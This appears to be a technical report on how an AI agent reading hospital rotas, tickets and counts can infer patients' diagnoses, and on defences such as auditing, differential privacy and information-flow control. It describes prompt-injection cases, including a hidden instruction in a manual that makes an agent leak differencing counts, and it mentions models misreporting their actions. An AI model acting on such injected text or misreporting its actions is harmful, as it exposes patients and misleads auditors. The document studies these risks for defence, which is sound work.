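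Combining sources often produces a good guess rather than proof. Lee may be on holiday, and the patient may be another regular member of ward 3's staff who wasn't due a shift this week. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of John, who bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no insurance claims for heart disease. A questioner who joins the customer, purchase and claims tables may conclude that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart condition, but he could equally have bought them for his mother. An agent that stores the guess in its memory as a fact can harm John whether or not the guess is right.

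### What refusals, errors and notices reveal

Even a refused request can reveal forbidden data. Some databases return a count of 0 but refuse counts from 1 to 4, on the reasoning that 0 doesn't describe anybody. If an agent asks such a database how many patients in room 12 have tuberculosis, it can infer from a refusal that at least one does.

Refusing to return 0 as well fixes that query but not all of them. Suppose ward 3 has exactly five tuberculosis patients, and the database returns that count. The agent then asks for the count without room 12, and the database refuses. The count must have fallen below 5, so the patient in room 12 has tuberculosis. The refusal revealed the diagnosis because the decision to refuse depended on hidden data. Zhang and Mendelzon's validity test avoids this by basing its decision only on views that the user may already read.

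Errors can expose the same kind of fact. If a request for p81's diagnosis returns "forbidden" and a request for p99's returns "not found", the agent has learned that p81 is a patient there and p99 isn't. A server can return the same error in both cases, but that confuses people who mistype a legitimate name. Useful messages from other tools are harder to remove. If a booking tool rejects a repair because "room 12 is in use until Friday", the agent learns an expected discharge date, but without the message it can't choose another day.

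Like the column name `hiv_status`, a key in a listing can reveal a clinical fact by itself. For example, `north/ward3/patients/p81/dialysis/flow` shows that p81 is on dialysis, whatever the flow value is. Lahjouji and Colaco note that structural details like this mostly leak through an agent's own queries and error messages, without an attack.

A notice that a record has changed can reveal more when the agent also sees a count. If the agent is told at 14:10 that p81's diagnosis has changed, and ward 3's tuberculosis count rises from 5 to 6 at 14:11, it can infer that p81 probably has tuberculosis. The time a query takes can also vary with the data and so leak information about it. Formal methods usually leave out such effects. For example, Zhang and colleagues, who built Blockaid, assume that users can't get around the policy through side channels, and they treat the database's structure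 as public.

### Do the permitted views determine the secret?

The hospital would like to check in advance whether its permissions add up to a leak. Suppose it writes everything the agent may ask as views V₁, …, Vₖ, and writes the secret as one more query S, such as "which patients have tuberculosis". The views determine the secret if, for every pair of databases D₁ and D₂,

Vᵢ(D₁) = Vᵢ(D₂) for every i implies S(D₁) = S(D₂)

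This is Blockaid's test, except that it leaves out the trace of earlier queries and checks the secret instead of the agent's new query. If the views determine the secret, the agent can work it out from data it is permitted to read.

If each answer depends only on the contents of the permitted views, any combination of the answers does too. A system that allows only such queries therefore can't reveal more than the views together do, however many queries the agent sends. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for Blockaid, showing that the program's output can't depend on data outside the policy. But the hospital still has to find out what the views reveal when combined.

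No program can always tell whether the answers to permitted queries determine the answer to a forbidden one, even when the queries are fairly simple. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015) proves this for conjunctive queries, which match rows across tables and join their conditions with "and", but can't use "or", "not" or counting. An example is "patients in a room that has an open repair ticket". The proof encodes a problem about rewriting strings of symbols that no program can solve in general. The question had been open since 1985, and one published argument that would have settled it the other way contained a mistake.

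The 2015 theorem allowed infinite databases, so a checker might still have been possible for real ones, which are finite. A 2016 follow-up by the same pair ruled this out, as *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2024) notes. Together, the results rule out a universal checker, one that takes any conjunctive views and any conjunctive secret and always returns a correct yes or no.

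A checker for a restricted set of views is still possible. Zhang, Panda and colleagues found a method that works when each view selects rows and columns from a single table and the secret is a join of several tables that uses none of them twice. The method turns the question into a logical formula, which a program can decide if the views' conditions are simple enough. They call the result "quite limited", because real views often contain joins. Other methods cover conjunctive views that each return a single column.

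The hospital can also run an easier check. *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules* (2024) studies a stricter relation, in which adding data to the views can only add to the secret's answer. A program can decide whether this relation holds for any conjunctive secret, even when the views are recursive. If it holds, that proves there is a leak, but there may be a leak even if it doesn't, since people also draw conclusions from missing data, such as a nurse's name missing from Wednesday's rota.

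A third option is to check the data the hospital has today. Gogacz and Marcinkowski note that the problem becomes decidable when the views' current contents are given. The hospital would have to repeat the check whenever the data changes, and the check could be slow. If a checker can't decide in time, it can refuse the new permission, as Blockaid refuses queries it can't decide in time.

Today's data also needs checking because the general test only determines whether the views reveal the secret on every possible database. Views can pass that test and still expose this week's patients. Suppose one view gives the number of patients on each ward, and another gives the number with tuberculosis. These counts don't generally determine who has the disease, but if ward 3 has eight patients this week and eight tuberculosis cases, they reveal all eight diagnoses.

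The test also ignores probability. If seven of the eight patients have the condition, the two views don't determine anyone's diagnosis, but anyone who reads them can be 87.5% sure that p81 has it. The test also covers only the listed views, so it misses anything the agent learns from a ticket or a conversation. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a diagnosis is private because the test finds it "not determined".

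The test is more dependable for comparing permissions. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (2023) ranks sets of queries by the information they reveal. One set ranks at least as high as another if its answers are always enough to work out the other's. If a proposed report can always be worked out from the agent's current views, the hospital can add it without revealing anything new from the same data.

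### Who does the combining?

An agent may combine data without anyone intending harm. Suppose the facilities manager asks for next week's drilling schedule and the reasons for it. The agent reads the rota, the tickets and the counts because all three affect the schedule, and it writes "avoid room 12, Lee is being treated for tuberculosis". Nobody asked for a diagnosis, and the agent may have included it only to be helpful. Giving the agent fewer sources would prevent this. An instruction to leave out personal reasons might also work, because in this case the model isn't working against anyone.

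Prompt injection lets an outsider direct the agent's queries. An attacker could hide a sentence in a boiler manual instructing the agent to include ward 3's tuberculosis count in the next parts order, along with the same count excluding room 12. The supplier could then subtract one from the other to learn whether the patient in room 12 has tuberculosis. Because the subtraction happens outside the hospital's systems, a filter that searches the agent's output for diagnoses would find only two harmless-looking numbers.

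A user can also direct the agent to run such queries. The facilities manager, who may see ward statistics but not diagnoses, could ask for one count on Monday and the other on Tuesday, in separate conversations and with a plausible reason for each. Protection against injected instructions doesn't help here, because the instructions come from the agent's own user. The manager could have sent the same queries by hand, but the agent makes it much easier to search through hundreds of groups.

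The database may receive the same two queries in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a careless schedule from a deliberate attempt. A limit on combined queries at the database therefore has to work regardless of motive.

### How often do language models give the pieces away?

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal tested whether models that guard separate pieces of data can detect when someone is combining those pieces. They wrote 119 synthetic scenarios with harmful and harmless combinations. In each scenario, several defending models held one table each, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. No single table contained the secret. An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, questioned the defenders in turn, and each could answer or refuse.

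The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so the experiment shows roughly the worst case for the defenders. They tested three defending models with several kinds of help. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful scenarios in which the attacker failed to get the secret, then the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| What the defenders used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
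|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and their own past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner had learned | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Shared histories and a vote, where any defender could block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

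With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro defenders apparently did not distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. With Qwen3-32B, 31.1% of harmful attempts failed, and so did 31.1% of harmless ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rates were 34.1%. Many of the "blocked" secrets may therefore be cases where the questioner or a defender made an ordinary mistake.

GPT-5 did distinguish them. It stopped 70.5% of harmful attempts without extra help, and 92.1% when given the list and its past questions. The same help made little difference to the other two models. So a record of earlier questions is useful only if the model can work out what they could reveal together, and models newer than GPT-5 may well be better at that.

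When asked to estimate what the questioner had learned, all three defenders became much more suspicious and also blocked more harmless work. Patil and colleagues also paired each harmful scenario with a harmless one and counted the pairs in which the defenders both prevented the leak and allowed the legitimate work. The best result was 61.8%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with voting. Differences of a few percentage points may not mean much, because the data was synthetic and Qwen3-32B was both attacker and judge.

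The experiment fits the case of a user directing an agent and, to some extent, that of an agent following injected instructions. The maintenance agent is in a weaker position than the defenders because it can read all the sources itself and there may be no other model to refuse its questions.

There is less evidence about agents that leak data while honestly doing their task. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a benchmark in which several agents need private information to finish a shared job. Leading models disclosed a large fraction of that information while cooperating normally. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests one agent across databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy, so the hospital would have to test its own agent. It could give the agent a month of invented rotas, tickets and counts, ask for a drilling schedule, and check whether any patient's name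 or diagnosis appears in the result.

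## Which defences limit combined queries, and what do they cost?

The two tuberculosis counts revealed a diagnosis because the database checked each query on its own. A database that kept its earlier answers could have refused the second count, a defence called query auditing. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe the auditor's problem as whether the answer to a new query Q, combined with the answers to Q₁, …, Qₙ, reveals something private. An offline auditor examines a finished list of queries and answers, so it finds breaches after they happen. An online auditor decides whether to release each new answer.

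Blockaid also keeps earlier answers, but it uses them to justify allowing a query. An auditor uses them to find reasons to refuse one.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose an agent may ask for the longest stay in a group of rooms but may not learn how long any one patient has stayed. Rooms 11, 12 and 13 hold one patient each, and a stay can be any positive length of time, measured exactly. The agent asks for the longest stay in the three rooms, and the answer is 9 days. It then asks for the longest stay in rooms 11 and 13.

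A simple online auditor looks up the true answer and refuses if releasing it would reveal someone's exact stay:

| True answer for rooms 11 and 13 | What it would reveal about room 12 | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | The patient has stayed at most 9 days | Answer |
| 6 days | The patient has stayed exactly 9 days | Refuse |

The auditor refuses only when room 12's patient is the one who has stayed 9 days. An agent that works this out learns from a refusal exactly how long that patient has stayed.

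Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed auditors whose refusals provably leak nothing. An auditor of this kind never uses the true answer to the new query when it decides:

1. It takes the new query and all the earlier queries and answers.
2. It considers every answer to the new query that is consistent with the earlier ones.
3. If any of those answers would reveal a protected value, it refuses.

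The agent already has all the information used in this decision, so it could predict the refusal, and the refusal therefore reveals nothing. In the example, the auditor refuses because 6 days is a possible answer, even when the true answer is 9 and would be harmless to release.

Kenthapadi and colleagues show that this works for maximum queries. A later paper, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, proposes a method for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

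Sums are easier to audit when the values can be any number. The auditor writes each query as a row with a 1 for every patient it covers and a 0 for everyone else. The questioner can work out one patient's value if adding and subtracting multiples of the rows can produce a row with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. For example, subtracting (1, 0, 1) from (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0), which isolates the second patient. This test uses only the queries, so its refusals can't depend on the data.

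The strict rule is useless for the tuberculosis counts. Any count might be 0, which would reveal that nobody in the group has the disease, so the auditor would have to refuse every count, including the first. The hospital could set the auditor to ignore unlikely answers when deciding whether to refuse a count, but then it would sometimes release one that reveals a diagnosis.

Auditing also lets one person's queries block another's. If the facilities manager first asks for the total length of stay outside room 12, the auditor has to refuse a nurse who later asks for the whole ward's total. Keeping separate query histories would solve this, but the two could then subtract one answer from the other to get the total for room 12. An auditor for `admissions` has no record of the staff rota or the repair tickets, so it can't stop the agent from working out that Lee is in room 12.

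### Closing a source once the agent has read another

The Chinese Wall rule, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989 with business consultants in mind, works across sources. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential files may not read a competing bank's, but may still read an oil company's. Administrators sort companies into conflict classes, and once a consultant reads one company's files, the rule bars them from the files of every other company in that class.

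The hospital could put the rota and the repair tickets in one class. An agent that reads only one of them can't connect Lee with room 12. The rule depends on which sources the agent has opened, not on their contents, so the agent can't learn anything about a patient from a refusal.

This defence prevents the agent from planning drilling around both staff absences and open tickets. An agent that opens the rota first by mistake loses access to the tickets, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by hiding an instruction in a manual.

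Brewer and Nash restricted writing as well as reading, because two consultants on opposite sides of a wall could otherwise pass information to each other. Agents can do the same through a shared memory. For example, one agent might save the week's absences there, and another that has read the tickets could retrieve them. So the hospital should keep one reading history for each user and each shared memory. If each agent had its own history, the facilities manager could get around the wall by starting a second agent. The hospital also can't safely reset the history after deleting an agent's memory if the manager still has that agent's report.

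### Adding noise to the counts

A database can also answer every query slightly wrongly. As reconstruction attacks show, a little noise on many answers isn't enough, so the hospital needs a way to measure how much protection remains. Differential privacy provides one. Lahjouji and Colaco describe it as a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of a mechanism's outputs. Formally, a mechanism M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one patient and any set S of possible answers,

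Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the amount of the privacy budget that an answer uses. At ε = 0.5, no answer can be more than about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely with a given patient in the data as without.

The usual mechanism for a count adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has density 1/(2b)·e^(−|x|/b). Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so a scale of b = 1/ε is enough, where ε is the privacy budget for that count. With a budget of 0.5, b = 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2·b, or about 2.8.

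Now the agent asks for the two tuberculosis counts again. The true values are still 6 and 5, but the agent might receive 8 and 3. The variances of the two noise terms sum to 2b² + 2b² = 16, so the difference has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a true difference of 1 fairly well. If the agent starts with even odds and guesses that room 12's patient has tuberculosis whenever the difference is above 0.5, it will be right about 56% of the time.

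Repeating the queries weakens this protection. If the agent gets 100 such pairs with fresh noise and averages them, the standard deviation falls to 4/√100 = 0.4, and the same guess is right about 89% of the time. Budget use adds up across answers, so 200 counts at 0.5 each use 100, and e^100 is so large that the guarantee means nothing. A total budget of 1 would have stopped the agent after one pair.

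The database could save each noisy answer and return it again when the agent repeats a query. This is sensible, but the agent can get around it by adding a condition that doesn't change which records are counted, or by counting each age group separately and adding the results, so the hospital still needs a limit across all queries.

That limit has to cover everyone who might compare answers. If 100 agents each have a budget of 1, each can get one pair of counts. By pooling their answers, they get 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as the single agent, without any of them exceeding its limit. In general, m agents with a budget of B each can use a total of mB on the same patient. The hospital therefore needs a single budget for agents that serve the same user, share a memory, or produce reports that reach the same manager.

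If 100 agents split a privacy budget of 1, each has 0.005 for each of its two counts, which requires noise of scale 200 on a ward with perhaps 30 patients. Asking once and sharing the answer is much better, because reusing a released number consumes no more of the budget. The hospital could publish a noisy table of tuberculosis counts by ward every Monday and let any agent read it as often as it likes. Each patient is on only one ward, so the whole table uses 0.5. A patient who stays for ten days appears in at most two of these tables, which together use 1.

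Adding noise makes counts less accurate, which matters most for small groups. With Laplace noise at a scale of 2, about 8% of counts are off by more than 5. An error that size hardly matters for a total of 400 patients, but it makes a count of 6 nearly useless to an engineer who needs to know how many rooms require special ventilation. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe an accuracy-first approach, in which the questioner states the accuracy they need and the mechanism uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to provide it. With Laplace noise, halving the error uses twice as much of the budget.

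When the budget runs out, the database refuses further queries. The refusal depends on how much of the budget the agents have used, not on the patients' data, so it reveals nothing about the patients. However, one agent stuck in a loop could use up everyone's budget in a minute.

Unlike a minimum group size, differential privacy keeps its guarantee whatever else the questioner has read. But the guarantee covers only the answers that go through the mechanism. The rota and the tickets are exact, so anyone can still use them to find out who is in room 12, even if noise is added to the tuberculosis counts.

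### Labels that follow the data

The hospital can also let the agent read the data but restrict where the data goes next. Information-flow control does this with labels that stay attached to the data as the agent copies, combines and sends it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

FIDES gives each piece of data a list of permitted readers and marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data, the result keeps only the readers that all the parts have in common, and it becomes untrusted if any part is:

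| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rota | Facilities manager, ward managers | Trusted |
| Repair tickets | Facilities manager, contractors | Untrusted |
| Schedule based on both | Facilities manager | Untrusted |

Here is what happens when the facilities manager asks the agent to summarise ward 3's tickets and send the summary to a contractor:

1. The agent's main model requests the tickets, and the software labels them as it reads them.
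2. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#tickets_0`.
3. The model asks a second, isolated model to summarise `#tickets_0`. The isolated model has no tools, and its summary goes into a new variable with the same labels.
4. The main model calls `send_message` with the contractor as the recipient and the new variable as the text.
5. FIDES checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the manager's request, so they are trusted, and the contractor is a permitted reader of the tickets. FIDES sends the message.

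A hidden instruction in a ticket can make the summary wrong, but it can't redirect the message to someone else. If the summary had also used the rota, the contractor wouldn't have been a permitted reader, and FIDES would have blocked the call.

Some tasks require the main model to see part of the data before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may allow such answers to influence a decision to act. But nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 cases, enough to pick out one of 400 patients, so the policy should also limit how many answers the main model receives.

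CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this pattern "code-then-execute". The main model writes a complete program from the user's request:

```
tickets = read_tickets("ward3")
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these", tickets)
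send_message("contractor7", summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program, and isolated models process any untrusted text. As in FIDES, that text can change the summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program.

### How much work the labels prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the hidden-instruction benchmark also used to test Progent. The injection counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the last column shows the mean of the completion rates in the benchmark's four areas.

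| Set-up | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, and the hidden variables let the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. But the safest set-ups still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed with checks on from 41% to 68%.

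The zeros depend on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a hospital won't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Some of the lost tasks also required what label checks are designed to prevent. Many banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A maintenance agent that needs to follow a boiler manual would regularly have the same problem.

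Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to keep more of the work. PACE checks each tool call just before it runs:

1. It freezes the call and traces each argument back to its source.
2. A path check looks for a route from protected data or untrusted text to a harmful effect, such as an email to an outsider. If there is one, PACE looks for the cheapest way to cut it, which usually means blocking the call.
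3. An authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that the software derives from the user's request. Text that the agent reads later can't widen them.
4. PACE combines the two results. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a call that the path check would block can still go ahead if it passes the authority check.

PACE and CaMeL were run on AgentDojo with three newer models. Each cell shows the success rate of the most effective group of attacks, then the share of tasks completed.

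| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| PACE | 0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

Attacks on CaMeL succeed more often than one would expect against a system that fixes its plan in advance. A competing team ran these tests, so the rates may partly reflect how that team set CaMeL up. When the researchers searched for new attacks on 30 cases, they succeeded in 21 without a defence and in none with PACE, which puts the true success rate against PACE below about 11% at 95% confidence.

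A separate test of PACE's parts suggests that the path check, which traces data, contributed less than the authority check. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks with Qwen, each check alone stopped every attack, but completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with the path check and to 64.6% with the authority check. This explains why the tested version lets one check overrule the other, but the proof that data can't take a forbidden path applies only to a stricter version. PACE can also reduce task completion more than the main results suggest. Completion fell by at most three percentage points across the full benchmarks, but from 66.7% to 33.3% on a sample from another benchmark, AgentDyn.

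### Disclosures that labels miss

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the kinds of control they surveyed, only information-flow control covers both leaks from combined data and inference across sessions. That seems true only if someone has labelled the dangerous combinations. The facilities manager may read the rota and the tickets, so the labels allow the agent to send the manager a schedule based on both, even if it shows that Lee is in room 12. Labels record where data came from, and the combination can be more sensitive than any of its sources. The hospital could add a rule that anything based on both the rota and the tickets counts as clinical, but someone has to think of that combination first. The two tuberculosis counts have the same problem, since their difference gets the same label as the counts.

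The agent's choice of action can also reveal information. If the manager tells it to book the contractor for Thursday if room 12 is empty and for Friday otherwise, the contractor can infer from the date alone whether someone is in the room. FIDES doesn't prevent this, and it also ignores what timing can reveal. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent reads confidential data, which would be too restrictive.

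PACE looks for protected values in outgoing text, even when the agent has encoded them, for example in base64. According to Li and colleagues, it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments, as well as data that a tool reads without declaring it. Short values cause false alarms, because a protected count of 6 would match every other 6 in the text.

A language model can recognise a paraphrase, but it can't provide a firm guarantee. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FLOWSEAL, a system that uses a language model to protect against people who persuade an agent to disclose data through ordinary-looking requests. Each protected record has a label that names its owner. When the agent tries to write or share something that would reach a recipient without clearance, ordinary code passes the proposed text and the relevant records to an isolated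 model, which returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model never receives the conversation, so the requester can't argue with it directly.

Across the tests, FLOWSEAL limited leaks to 0–3.3% of the protected items. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack inferred facts from what the agent left unchanged in a document. It obtained 34.7% of the protected items under an earlier defence and none under FLOWSEAL. The proof that protected data can't leak excludes mistakes by the isolated model, and the design doesn't cover prompt injection. The isolated model also checks one output at a time, so it could miss a secret that the agent spreads across several messages.

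### Fixed queries and separate agents

Often the hospital can avoid these problems by giving the agent fewer ways to combine data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe agents that only choose from a list of prepared actions, which may include database queries with blanks to fill in:

```sql
SELECT patients FROM ward_counts
WHERE site = 'north' AND ward = :ward;
```

If the north site has 20 wards and the software accepts only their names, the agent has 20 possible queries. The hospital can review all 20 answers together before it approves the template. If the template had a second blank for a room to exclude, the agent could again find that room's count by subtraction. Even without that blank, the agent can compare Monday's answer with Tuesday's, so the hospital should also decide how often to update the counts.

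In the strictest version of this pattern, the result goes only to the user, not back to the model. Text in the result then can't influence the agent, but the agent also can't use the count to plan. A looser version that returns a number to the agent would be enough for the drilling schedule.

Another option is to give each source its own agent. One agent reads the rota and reports whether ward 3 has enough staff on Thursday, and another reads the tickets and reports whether the work is noisy. Ordinary code accepts only "yes" or "no" from each and picks the day. Neither agent can connect Lee with room 12, and an instruction hidden in a ticket can at most change one answer. However, the manager gets a date without an explanation, and the system misses any useful connection that the code doesn't check for.

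Zhang and colleagues propose disposable agents that separate tasks instead of sources, so an injected instruction can't carry over to the next task in an agent's memory. But the results all return to a persistent agent, which keeps the user's long-term data. If one task reports Lee's absence and the next reports the ticket for room 12, the persistent agent can combine the two facts.

### Limits on volume and Meta's data warehouse

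A limit on the number of queries mainly slows down attacks that need many of them. At 20 queries a day, a 1,024-query search for a tracker would take 52 days, but the two tuberculosis counts would take a few seconds.

Meta described a more elaborate limit in 2025, for agents that help employees get access to its data warehouse. An employee who is still exploring often needs only a small part of a restricted table. The company's "partial data preview" handles such requests in these steps:

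1. A data-user agent works out why the employee needs the data from their recent activity, such as code changes, tasks and incident reports, together with their profile and the shape of the query. The shape includes whether the query calculates totals or takes a random sample.
2. A data-owner agent identifies the tables and columns involved, and reads their descriptions and the owner's written procedures.
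3. A language model in the data-owner agent proposes a decision and gives its reasons.
4. Fixed rules calculate the risk, and a guardrail makes sure that the decision is consistent with the result.

Each employee also has a daily data-access budget based on how much data they typically use. Meta calls this budget the first line of defence. The agents can suggest a less restricted table or rewrite a query to avoid restricted columns, which may make the limits less frustrating. Meta tests the system daily against past requests, but the account includes no accuracy figures.

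This budget measures how much data an employee reads, whereas a differential privacy budget measures how much the answers can reveal about one person. A hijacked agent that tries to copy a whole table would soon reach Meta's limit, but two counts use almost none of it, even if their difference reveals a diagnosis. The fixed rules might catch such a pair, but only if they take earlier queries into account.

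The allowance also renews every day, so an agent can spread its queries over many days. That is reasonable for limiting damage, since it gives staff time to notice a problem, but it doesn't cap what the agent can learn in a year.

### Matching the defence to the questioner

| Defence | What it guarantees | Against whom | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable auditing | The answers never fix a protected value, and refusals add nothing | Anyone whose queries are in the shared history | Many harmless queries, and all exact yes-or-no counts under the strict rule |
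| Chinese Wall | No one reads two conflicting sources | Users and agents whose reading the system tracks | Jobs that need both sources |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what the answers reveal about any one patient | Anyone within the shared budget, whatever else they have read | Exact counts and small groups |
| Labels, as in FIDES | Correctly labelled data goes only to permitted readers through direct flows | Injected instructions and careless agents | Tasks in which untrusted text has to guide the agent |
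| Isolated content check, as in FLOWSEAL | A check on every outgoing text, with no firm limit on mistakes | People who manipulate the agent with ordinary requests | Some legitimate sharing |
| Fixed templates | Only queries that someone has reviewed | Users, injected instructions and careless agents | Questions that nobody prepared |
| Separate agents with yes-or-no outputs | No single agent reads all the pieces | Injected instructions and careless agents | Explanations and unexpected connections |
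| Volume limits | A ceiling on how much leaves in a day | Hijacked agents that copy in bulk | Large legitimate analyses |

The facilities manager is the hardest questioner to defend against, because the manager is allowed to read several sources and can spread queries over many days. Labels offer little protection, since they already permit the manager to read each piece. The hospital would need to use differential privacy for statistics about diagnoses and keep either the rota or the exact room-level tickets away from the manager's agents.

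For the maintenance agent's ordinary work, fixed templates for ward counts and a separate agent for the rota are probably enough. They take little work to set up, and an administrator can understand them without a proof. Labels on outgoing messages would add protection against a poisoned manual. The ventilation engineer still needs an exact answer, which rules out adding noise. Infection-control staff could give the engineer a list of rooms that need special ventilation, without the diagnoses. Someone reading the list could still guess why those rooms are on it, so the hospital should treat it as clinical data and not give the agent access to it.

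## What must an audit record contain to show what an agent saw?

In March, patient p81 asks whether the maintenance agent ever obtained the diagnosis. The hospital's current rules can't settle this, so someone has to look up what happened, and they may need to know any of these things:

- What did the agent request?
- What did it receive?
- What could it, or anyone who read its reports, have worked out?

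A log of query text answers only the question about requests. Suppose the log contains this query from 12 January:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions
WHERE ward = 'ward3' AND diagnosis = 'tuberculosis'
  AND room <> 'room12';
```

If an auditor reruns the query in March, the database returns 9 because different patients are on the ward. In January the query returned 5, just after the agent had received 6 for the whole ward. The query text doesn't show either January result. Even if the data stays the same, the query can return a different answer if an administrator redefined the view `ward_counts` in February or added a row policy.

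An auditor can't tell from a single record whether someone could infer protected data, because that kind of leak comes from comparing two answers. The auditor has to collect everything that the same user, agent or shared memory received and test it together, as an offline query auditor does. This only works if the records contain the answers or a way to recover them.

### One complete record

Suppose contractor 7 reports cold radiators on ward 3, and the maintenance agent starts a sub-agent to check the rooms. The record of its request might look like this:

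```json
{
  "record": "r-20931",
  "trace": "4f1c9a6e2b7d40538e12c6a9d07b3f54",
  "time": "2027-01-12T14:04:07Z",
  "source": "router-north",
  "user": "contractor7",
  "agent": "maintenance-agent",
  "subagent": "radiator-check-2",
  "task": "ticket-482",
  "operation": "query",
  "requested": "north/ward3/room$*/temperature",
  "rules_version": "2027-01-08.3",
  "rule": "ask for room temperatures",
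  "decision": "allow",
  "returned": [
    { "key": "north/ward3/room11/temperature",
      "written": "2027-01-12T14:03:40Z", "value": 17.5 },
    { "key": "north/ward3/room12/temperature",
      "written": "2027-01-12T14:03:52Z", "value": 21.0 },
    { "key": "north/ward3/room14/temperature",
      "written": "2027-01-11T22:15:09Z", "value": 18.0 }
  ],
  "previous_hash": "9b02e7..."
}
```

The pattern covers every room on the ward, but only three sensors returned readings. If room 13's sensor was offline, the agent never saw data from that room, though the pattern alone would suggest it had. Room 14's reading was 16 hours old, which might explain a bad repair decision. `rules_version` lets the auditor retrieve the rules that applied at 14:04. The names of the user, agent and sub-agent come from the delegated token, and every source puts the same `trace` value in its records.

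Ordinary code, rather than the model, has to write the audit record. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so its own account of the task isn't evidence.

Temperatures are harmless enough to copy into the record. For clinical data the hospital has to choose how much of the answer to keep:

| What the record keeps | What an auditor can do later | Drawback |
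|---|---|---|
| The values | Read exactly what the agent received | The log becomes another copy of the data |
| Keys or row numbers, with version times | Look up the old values | The source has to keep its history as long as the log |
| A keyed hash of the values | Test whether a suspected answer is the real one | Nobody can recover an answer they can't guess |

The hash needs a secret key, as in HMAC, because a ward count or a diagnosis code is easy to guess from a plain hash. For a document search, the record should list the passages returned and their versions, because the same search will rank passages differently once the index changes.

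### Subscriptions, caches and refusals

A subscription produces one request and then months of deliveries. The log needs one record of when the subscription started, with the pattern and the rule version, one for each later permission check that changed the outcome, and one of when the subscription ended. It also needs some account of the deliveries. If 400 rooms each send one temperature a minute, recording all 576,000 daily deliveries would take about 300 megabytes a day at 524 bytes each, the average size of Shah and Kathrotia's records.

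The hospital can save most of that space by writing one record per hour that lists the keys delivered and the first and last message number for each. An auditor can then find the values in the storage's history, if it has one. If the record holds only the pattern and the start and end times, the auditor has to assume that the agent received everything published under the pattern between those times. That may be enough for p81, because `north/*/room$*/temperature` doesn't overlap `north/*/patients/**`. No delivery under the temperature pattern could have carried a diagnosis, as long as the router checked the key of each message it sent.

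Cached answers are easy to leave out of an audit record, because the source receives no request to log. If the agent's software reuses the facilities manager's ward count for someone else, the software should write its own record with the new recipient, the current rule version and a pointer to the original record. It should do the same when the agent recalls a fact from memory.

A record of a refusal needs the requested pattern, the rule that blocked it (or "default") and the exact error the agent received, since an error can reveal a fact. Refusals are also warnings. A maintenance agent that suddenly asks for `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis` has probably read a poisoned manual or been given the wrong task, and the hospital would want to know the same day.

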